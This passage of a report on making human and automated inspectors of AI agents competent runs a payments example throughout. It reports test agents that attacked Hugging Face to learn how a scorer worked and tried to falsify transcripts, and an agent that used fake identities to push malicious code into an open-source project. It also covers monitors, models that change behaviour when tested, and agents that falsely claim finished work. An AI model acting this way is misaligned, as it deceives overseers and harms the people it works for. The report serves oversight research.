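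The rule would help when a connection returns only the latest 100 invoices. If the supplier has sent 2,340, a statement of scope would show that "no duplicate found" applies to only a small fraction of them. But if the connection cuts off its results without warning, the harness could report the reading as complete. The company can test for this by planting a duplicate far down the archive and seeing whether the check finds it.

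### Transcripts that agents tried to falsify

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. The three had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

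The agents also extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were false in places. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that all the falsifications the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. The agents altered some activity logs they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no agent successfully edit the transcripts' original source. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

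Most of the evidence therefore held up, but the case exposes a weakness in grade 1, which relies on the agent being unable to alter the provider's log unnoticed. Some of these agents got false material into the provider's transcripts as they were being written. A signature would not have helped, because it would have certified the false entry. The software that keeps the record must run somewhere the agent can't interfere with it. For a payment, the bank or payment system should record what it paid, and the inspector shouldn't rely on a record made in the agent's workspace.

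In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) argues that people should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Rein also notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. This makes now a good time to move the recording out of the agents' reach, before they get better at hiding misbehaviour.

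METR's evidence was also incomplete. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and it excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and the quality of its own investigation. The first visit lasted two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the activity was still missing. They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They studied only agents that had used the shared message board, so their findings don't establish how the other agents in the test behaved. METR states most of these limits near the start of its report, which is a good example of declaring the scope of a whole investigation.

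The investigators also couldn't read everything they had. Some transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case, the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. So although the investigators had the raw records, they often relied on summaries, mostly written by a model involved in the activity. A company that has an AI summarise 10,000 payments a day for its inspector will have the same problem. It should at least give the inspector the original records for every payment that needs a verdict.

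### What outsiders may see and what they may publish

After the attack, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees well before anything goes wrong. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't learn about from the model alone.

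This kind of access has already produced useful findings. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have been very unlikely to find them.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on whether the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat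 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow METR to query checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and to read records of the model's attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

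When an inspector sees more confidential evidence, the public may be able to check less of the result. Two of METR's reports on Anthropic show this. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

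METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report with undisclosed cuts, because readers know how far they have to rely on METR's judgement. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check whether one would. A second group with the same access would probably do more to resolve this than a longer public summary.

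The terms for Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes allow much the same redactions as Anthropic's proposal for outside evaluators. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has some merit, because OpenAI can later be held to a formal statement but not to an employee's casual remark. It also lets OpenAI keep awkward information out of the report by declining to confirm it. The main protection against this is that Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

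All of this access depends on the developer's invitation. METR writes that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A company that buys an agent is in a stronger position because it can make access a condition of the contract. To inspect a payment, it needs the original log entries rather than the provider's summaries, and the right to tell its own auditor what the provider has withheld, but it doesn't need checkpoints.

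### Evidence that may become less informative

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2, 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the system as well as the inspector, and it can decline even if the inspector keeps the same access.

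The most informative evidence is currently often the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this text outperform monitors that see only actions. A payments agent may write that a supplier's record needs a procurement review and then pay the supplier without one. A monitor that sees only a payment for the right amount will probably miss this, but one that reads the reasoning can catch it.

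*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the institute based on interviews with 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways in which such evidence could deteriorate. Models may stop reasoning in text that people can read, though the experts disagree about whether designs that reason without text will take over. Agents now store memories and pass messages as text, but they may switch to numerical formats that no inspector can read directly. In the purchasing pipeline, that would hide the handoff between the agent that matches invoices and the one that pays them. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes the tests less informative about ordinary work.

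Records of actions should last longer, because a payment has to reach a bank account whatever form the agent's reasoning takes. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight that is insufficient on its own. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but a payment to a fraudster usually looks like any other payment. Inspectors might instead examine a model's internal activity. Simple versions are beginning to appear in products, but according to the report, the more advanced methods are too immature for most work where safety depends on them.

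The May report rests largely on expert judgement. The institute has since tested frontier models before their release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This affects a lot of current practice because, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

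A chain of thought is the agent's own account, even while it is readable. A signed and witnessed copy proves that the model wrote "supplier confirmed by phone", but not that anyone phoned. A company should use the reasoning to decide which payments to examine more closely, and base the verdict on the invoice, the supplier's record and the call. Those sources will be just as informative if the next model's reasoning is unreadable.

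### What access costs

Invoices contain personal information, especially when suppliers are individuals who work from home. An inspector who can search every invoice can look up a neighbour's income. For most verdicts, the inspector needs only the payment's records and the supplier's history, so the company can restrict access to those and log each search. Checks for duplicate or split invoices need a wider search, but a program can run it and show the inspector only the matches.

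Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle when the inspector does not work for the agent's provider. The provider may reasonably refuse to hand over its model or the instructions that make its agent better than a rival's. It has a much weaker case for withholding the record of what the agent did with a customer's money, because that record reveals little about how the agent works.

Each new inspector is also another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will keep attracting such attempts. An inspector's login to the payment system should therefore allow it to read and hold payments, but not to create or change them.

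These drawbacks come mostly from giving access to the log, and much less from protecting its integrity. The bank that witnesses the log receives only a root hash, from which it can't work out a single payee or amount. A provider that refuses to show outsiders its log to keep it confidential can still send them the root hash every hour. It then can't rewrite the log without being detected if a court or an auditor later reads it.

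## What makes a human inspector competent

An inspector can have the original invoice, the supplier's record and an old phone number for the supplier, and still release a payment to a fraudster. The inspector may not know how invoice fraud works, or may know it well but be checking less carefully after approving four hundred payments that day.

A competent inspector catches most of the faults in a particular kind of work without delaying much sound work. The inspector needs to know the work, such as what a payment policy allows, and how agents fail, for example by reporting a phone call that nobody made. The inspector also needs skill in judging evidence and the conditions to apply that knowledge and skill, namely enough time, a manageable workload, attention and practice. The EU's AI Act requires "necessary competence" without distinguishing between knowledge, skill and conditions, while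 the training and mentoring in ISO/IEC 17020 mostly build knowledge and skill.

### Knowing the work and knowing agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, a company that needs someone to inspect an agent's accounting work would probably do better with an experienced accounts clerk than with a keen user of agents.

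Someone can use agents a lot without knowing their typical faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. An inspector who knows this will check the ledger itself rather than rely on the agent's claim.

A general awareness of danger seems to help less. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more by habit. The developers reported their own habits, so their actual behaviour may differ.

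Someone who is careful in one kind of inspection may not be careful in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. A company should therefore authorise inspectors for particular decision points, as airlines authorise theirs for particular inspections.

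### Judging the evidence

Evidence is diagnostic if it would probably look different for a fraudulent payment. A matching total is not very diagnostic, because a fraudster who has seen the order can copy the amount. Calling the supplier on the old number is much more diagnostic. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, many participants ran generic checks that the faulty code would pass, and some misread a result that exposed the defect.

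Participants seldom realised they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* also found that inspectors' confidence was a poor guide to when further inspections would improve accuracy. A company therefore shouldn't rely on inspectors to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure. It is better to have them record what they checked.

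Time spent on a task was a better sign of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

People can improve with feedback. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of that. But alertness faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. Only six people made those 11 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is worrying for anyone who inspects long runs of good payments.

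### How much trained inspectors miss

Trained inspectors with clear requirements also miss faults. In a study by See, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones.

Suppose an inspector with the same error rates checks 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. The inspector would catch eight or nine of the frauds and hold about 347 sound payments. Anyone can catch every fraud by holding every payment, so a test of competence has to measure the false-flag rate as well as the miss rate.

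Hospitals often have a second person check medicines. In a randomised simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have caught about 89% (1 − 0.337²). Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, catching 63% alone and 83% in pairs. Less experienced nurses checked less well as the first of two checkers than alone.

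On real wards, the second check is often not independent. Observers at an Australian children's hospital watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but nurses did one for only 36. For most of the rest, the first nurse gave the second nurse details of what to check. These compulsory checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors, but checks that nurses chose to make were.

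*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews why nurses skip these checks. The reasons it lists are interruptions, the lack of a second nurse, high workloads, crowded rooms and a belief that the check isn't needed. Most of these are problems with the ward that would affect any nurse working there.

### Whether attention belongs to the person or the post

One way to decide whether something is part of an inspector's competence is to ask whether they would take it to a new job. An inspector who left would keep their knowledge of invoice fraud, but a limit of thirty seconds per payment would apply to whoever replaced them.

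By this test, attention depends largely on the inspector's job. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. But Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They are very unlikely to have forgotten within one session what a dangerous command looks like, so the drop suggests that their attention declined.

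Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people evidently can be critical when they have a whole plan to consider, though some of those rejections may reflect taste.

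How well a person can inspect an agent's actions also depends on the design of the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

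Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's observation period to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the results best but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable.

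The inspector still has some responsibility. Some people concentrate better than others, and inspectors may be the first to notice that they have stopped reading. They are also partly responsible for practising their skills, though the employer decides whether they get to use them. An authorisation should cover both the person and the conditions. A clerk may be competent to release 20 payments a day with the supplier records open, but not 200 a day from a phone.

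### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They start from an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to step in when it fails.

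An overseer of agents needs to judge each action as an expert would while following a plan that unfolds faster than anyone can read. But people who hand their work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, so those skills weaken. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

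This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. The evidence that people trust automation too much and tire of prompts is fairly strong, and it fits Anthropic's test. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes from research on other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of working with agents, and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures how well an inspector performs after a year of approving agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues call the training effect a "potential" feedback loop.

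They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. Agents are also changing faster than people can adapt to them.

That is a reasonable reply, but there are some signs that users adapt. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at finding hidden defects. Neither result rules out a slow decline, since few people have used agents for long. Employers have good reason to act on the loss of attention now, and regular practice is an easy precaution against a loss of skill.

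Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- Add deliberate friction, for example by having inspectors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Reserve sign-off for actions that need judgement, group related actions into one review, and leave mechanical checks to software.
- Watch for shrinking review times and plant known errors to see whether inspectors catch them.
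- Train people to distinguish fluent output from correct output, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs across shifts.
- Choose reviewers who know the work and don't gain from approving it.

They don't test the package as a whole, and they warn that monitoring inspectors is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. The first remedy would be easy to try in the purchasing pipeline. A clerk could look up the supplier and write down the account to pay before seeing the account the agent proposes.

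### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and a person has to approve each one. At 30 seconds each, that takes four hours and ten minutes of unbroken attention. In practice, people would probably go faster. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that people spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 500 approvals take just over an hour, but the workload looks manageable only because people are checking very little.

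At the rate Waghmare and Sufi found, a rule that stopped only writes would send the inspector 108 of the 500 calls. If only 20 of those are real decision points, a rule that stopped only those would leave the inspector 88 fewer calls to review.

| What reaches the inspector | Items a day | Total time at 30 seconds each | Time for each item in 250 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
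| Every write | 108 | 54 minutes | 2 minutes 19 seconds |
| Decision points only | 20 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes 30 seconds |

The extra time for each item matters more than the hours saved. In twelve minutes an inspector can open the original invoice and phone the supplier. A larger share of the items they see are also faulty, which probably helps them stay alert. If two of the 500 actions are faulty and both are among the 20, the inspector sees one fault in every ten items instead of one in 250.

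Giving inspectors fewer actions to review isn't enough by itself to make them competent. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight actions through and sent people the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. However, 18 prompts in a couple of minutes would hardly tire anyone, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

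*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired approvers and concluded that showing them fewer prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. In its tests, a limit on the total paid stopped agents from avoiding approval by splitting a payment. But a filter based on amounts would still never show the inspector a change of bank details.

The amount of review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A company should measure how much review an agent needs before buying it, since a cheaper agent may need more inspectors.

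### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test of Claude Mythos 5, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from adding malicious code to a real open-source software project that nobody had told it to target. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

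The code could not enter the project without approval, so the maintainer was at a hold point. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for dangerous software, which reveals far more than reading the contributor's description. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student warned the maintainer. An inspector should be easy to reach and willing to listen to people with no formal role in the inspection.

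AISI says human judgement and caution helped prevent the worst outcomes, but that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal shows that a person can stop an agent, but not how often people will. A reviewer also has more reason to suspect strangers pressing for approval than a routine invoice from a familiar supplier.

### Testing an inspector

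The most direct test uses planted, or "seeded", faults. For the purchasing pipeline, a tester would add realistic fraudulent payments to the queue at different times of day, along with legitimate payments that look odd. The inspectors should know that the company plants faults but not which payments are tests. The harness must hold every planted fraud, even if an inspector approves it, so that a miss doesn't send real money.

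Catching a few planted faults is weak evidence that an inspector is competent. If an inspector's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. An inspector who misses 10% of faults would still have about a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. A perfect score on 30 faults is therefore evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the miss rate is below about 10%. To show that it is below about 5%, the inspector would have to catch about 60 out of 60.

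The company should also record results for each type of fault. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants typically dealt correctly with six of eight items, but only 55% identified a documented allergy and only 55% noticed that the drug was wrong. A payments inspector with a good average could similarly be poor at spotting changed bank details. The planted faults should include frauds and errors that have already cost the company money.

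Watching an inspector work can reveal problems that a score doesn't. At the Australian hospital, a record that two nurses had checked a dose would not have shown that one had told the other what to expect. Someone watching a payments inspector can see whether the inspector opens the original invoice, calls the old phone number and waits for an answer. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so the observer should also read the logs of a few inspections from other days.

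The company can use the same tests to limit how many payments an inspector reviews in a session. It should compare catch rates early and late in a session and set the limit below the point where they begin to fall. Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts came from paid testers looking at commands, so it would be a poor limit for payments. Once an inspector reaches the limit, the remaining payments should wait or go to another qualified inspector. Reid and colleagues point out that oversight can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it, so the company can't wait for a loss to show that the limit is too high.

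Inspectors should requalify at set intervals and after a long absence, several missed faults, or a change to the agent's model, since a new model may make different mistakes. The test should include processing some invoices from start to finish without the agent, which also gives them practice. An inspector who fails should stop releasing that kind of payment until they have retrained and passed. Someone should also recheck a sample of the payments the inspector has released since their last pass, much as an inspection body must review earlier inspections when it finds a defective instrument.

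## What makes an automated inspector competent

A company can test software with planted frauds just as it tests a clerk, and more cheaply, because a program can judge 300 of them in an afternoon without getting tired. The test is also more important for software, because a company can learn something about a clerk from an interview or a certificate but very little from a supplier's description about how many frauds a program will catch.

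An automated inspector, like a clerk, is competent at a decision point if it misses few real faults (a low miss rate) and flags few sound actions (a low false-flag rate). Both rates are measurements, so they apply only to the version of the program that was tested, doing the same job, on faults like those in the test. This is true whether the company treats the program as an inspector or, as ISO/IEC 17020 does, as inspection equipment.

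### Rules, classifiers and language models

A fixed rule checks only the exact conditions its author wrote, and it may not be running at all. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules, so its name and version don't show what it checks. They want auditors to record the configuration in force. A company can also plant one violation of each rule and see whether the harness blocks each one.

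A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples, such as past invoices marked "fraud" or "sound". It scores each new invoice, and the company holds the payment if the score is above a threshold it has chosen. A classifier can check for things that are hard to spell out, such as a general resemblance to earlier frauds, but it tends to fail on cases unlike its examples. Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also holds more sound payments. This trade-off is easy to abuse. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 2% miss rate at one threshold and a 0.5% false-flag rate at another, although no single threshold achieves both.

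A language model can work from a requirement written in ordinary words, such as "hold the payment if nothing in the file supports the supplier's reason for changing banks", so no one has to supply a formula or a thousand examples. But the model may give different verdicts on the same file, accept a persuasive forgery, or miss the same faults as an agent built on a similar model. It can overlook an error or flag one before it has happened. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a search agent returned the wrong town and a manager agent accepted it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the whole run safe, while Gemini 3 Flash raised an alarm over the manager's plan, before the error had happened.

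### Why both error rates matter

An inspector can avoid every miss by flagging everything, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate "together or not at all".

An inspector with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the purchasing pipeline makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are faulty, and the inspector has a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-flag rate. It catches 18 of the 20 faults, but it also flags 2% of the 9,980 sound decisions, which is about 200. Only 18 of the roughly 218 flags, or about 8%, point to actual faults.

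In general, if a share b of decisions is faulty, m is the miss rate and f is the false-flag rate, then:

share of flags that are real = b(1−m) / (b(1−m) + (1−b)f)

| Miss rate | False-flag rate | Faults caught, out of 20 | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18 | about 200 | 8% |
| 0% | 2% | 20 | about 200 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 18 | about 20 | 47% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 14 | about 20 | 41% |
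| 0% | 100% | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |

Eliminating every miss barely changes the share of flags that are real, while cutting false flags to a tenth of their current number raises it to nearly half. A company whose staff have begun to ignore the flags should therefore work on lowering the false-flag rate first, as long as it checks that the miss rate hasn't risen as a result.

An inspector can be useful even if only 8% of its flags are real. Overall, one decision in 500 was faulty, but the rate was one in 12 among flagged decisions and about one in 4,900 among the rest. The flags help identify which payments to check by phone, but they are too unreliable to justify rejecting payments automatically, since eleven of every twelve rejections would be wrong.

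The share of flags that are real also depends on where the company puts the inspector. If all 20 faults were among 500 changes of bank details, and the inspector checked only those changes, it would catch the same 18 faults and raise about 10 false flags. Nearly two thirds of its flags would then be real, without any improvement to the program.

### How many planted faults are enough

Engineers who look for cracks in metal have a convention for judging an inspector's competence. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023) is the current edition of a standard for parts that need a measured probability of detection. In *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) explain that an earlier edition required 95% confidence that an inspection method, as used by a particular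 inspector, detects at least 90% of flaws. One approved demonstration uses at least 29 specimens with flaws of the same target size.

The number 29 comes from the same calculation as for a human inspector. An inspector that catches only 90% of faults has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching all 29. With 28 faults the chance is 5.2%, just too high for 95% confidence. To support 99% detection, the inspector must catch all of 299 faults, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For low miss rates, the number of faults needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate the company wants to rule out.

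An inspector that catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of scoring 29 out of 29, so the test will reject many good inspectors. A company can allow one miss if it plants 46 faults instead, and the result supports the same claim. It has to choose the number in advance, because if it adds faults after each disappointing score, or lets the supplier try again, a weak inspector will eventually pass by chance. If a supplier submitted 14 different versions, each with a true detection rate of 90%, there would be about an even chance that at least one would score 29 out of 29.

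The result also applies only to the kind of fault tested. NASA's 29 specimens all have flaws of one size, and catching 29 forged bank letters is no evidence that an inspector can catch duplicate invoices. A company that identifies five kinds of fault at each of the pipeline's four decision points needs 580 planted faults for the 90% claim and 5,980 for the 99% claim. Few companies will write 5,980 realistic frauds, so most should reserve the stricter test for the faults that could cost them most.

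When 29 specimens are too hard to make, a method from Koshti and colleagues can use as few as ten, because it records the strength of the signal from each flaw instead of only counting hits and misses. But it requires a signal that grows with the size of the flaw, and it makes assumptions about how the signals vary. An AI inspector may give a score too, but a fraud has no size for the score to grow with, so a company has little reason to expect the method to carry over.

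Sound cases are easier to find because the company has years of ordinary payments. If the inspector flags none of 299 sound cases, that supports a false-flag rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500 cases with no false flags. As in a clerk's test, some of the sound cases should look odd, because almost any inspector seems careful when the invoices are tidy.

### Faults that the test left out

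The calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble a random draw from the faults the inspector will meet. Suppose an inspector catches 299 out of 299 planted frauds, and its true miss rate for frauds like those is 1%. If one in ten real frauds is of a kind the test left out, and the inspector misses all of those, its overall miss rate is 10.9%. Planting another thousand frauds of the kinds already tested wouldn't reveal the problem.

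Crack inspectors face a similar problem because they often test on deliberately cut notches. Koshti and colleagues define a "transfer function" that relates the signals from artificial flaws to those from natural ones. A company can make a cruder comparison by running past fraud cases through the inspector along with the planted ones. If the inspector catches 95% of the planted frauds but only 60% of the past ones, the planted frauds are too easy.

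Unlike a crack, a fraudster will also look for the inspector's blind spot. If an inspector misses 1% of forged letters, someone who sends 100 different letters has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The fraudster can then reuse that letter, and a fixed rule will pass it every time. An average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how well an inspector stops someone who can keep trying. Having skilled testers attack the inspector, and recording how many attempts and how much time they need to get a payment released, is more informative.

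Anthropic has automated some of this work for the classifiers that guard its models against misuse. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated attack system with the outsiders who took part in bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. These bounties pay people for finding ways past the safeguards. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed everything the participants found together, and it declared that goal complete in October. An automated system can keep attacking the classifiers as they change, whereas a fixed set of planted faults becomes outdated.

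An agent trained on an automated inspector's approvals can also adapt to what the inspector misses, as it can with tired users' approvals. The inspector would then miss a larger share of the faults in that agent's work, while its score on an old set of faults stayed the same. The developer should not use the inspector that qualifies an agent to train that agent.

### Alarms during multi-agent runs

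Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model to inspect multi-agent runs as they unfold. At each step, the model has access only to what has happened so far. It either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. The training runs covered mathematics, coding and general tasks such as web research. Some of the faulty runs had failed naturally, while in others the researchers had planted an error and let the agents continue from it.

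On runs kept out of training, the small model named the right step in 59.5% of the faulty runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the safe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, named the right step almost as often, at 54.0%, but raised false alarms in 43.2% of the safe runs. Comparing only how often the models named the right step would miss this difference in false alarms.

For the false-alarm rate, a sound run counts as wrongly flagged if the inspector objects at any step, which is the right measure for a company that stops the run at each alarm. An inspector that wrongly flags just 2% of steps, independently, will interrupt about 40% of sound 25-step runs. A company therefore has to know whether a supplier's false-alarm rate is per step, per payment or per run.

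The 2.4% is probably optimistic for ordinary work. To count as safe, a run had to reach the right answer, contain no invalid tool calls and pass a model's check that every step fitted its purpose. Real successful runs often include a clumsy but harmless step, which an inspector may flag. The small model also did much worse on general tasks than on mathematics and code, scoring 49 out of 100 against 77 to 79 on a measure that combines missed and misplaced alarms.

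### Finding the step that caused a failure

In a related benchmark, Who&When, the inspector is given a failed run and must identify which agent and which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled nearly all of these systems, each for a single question, and their runs had at most ten steps. One was built by hand, and its runs had up to 130 steps.

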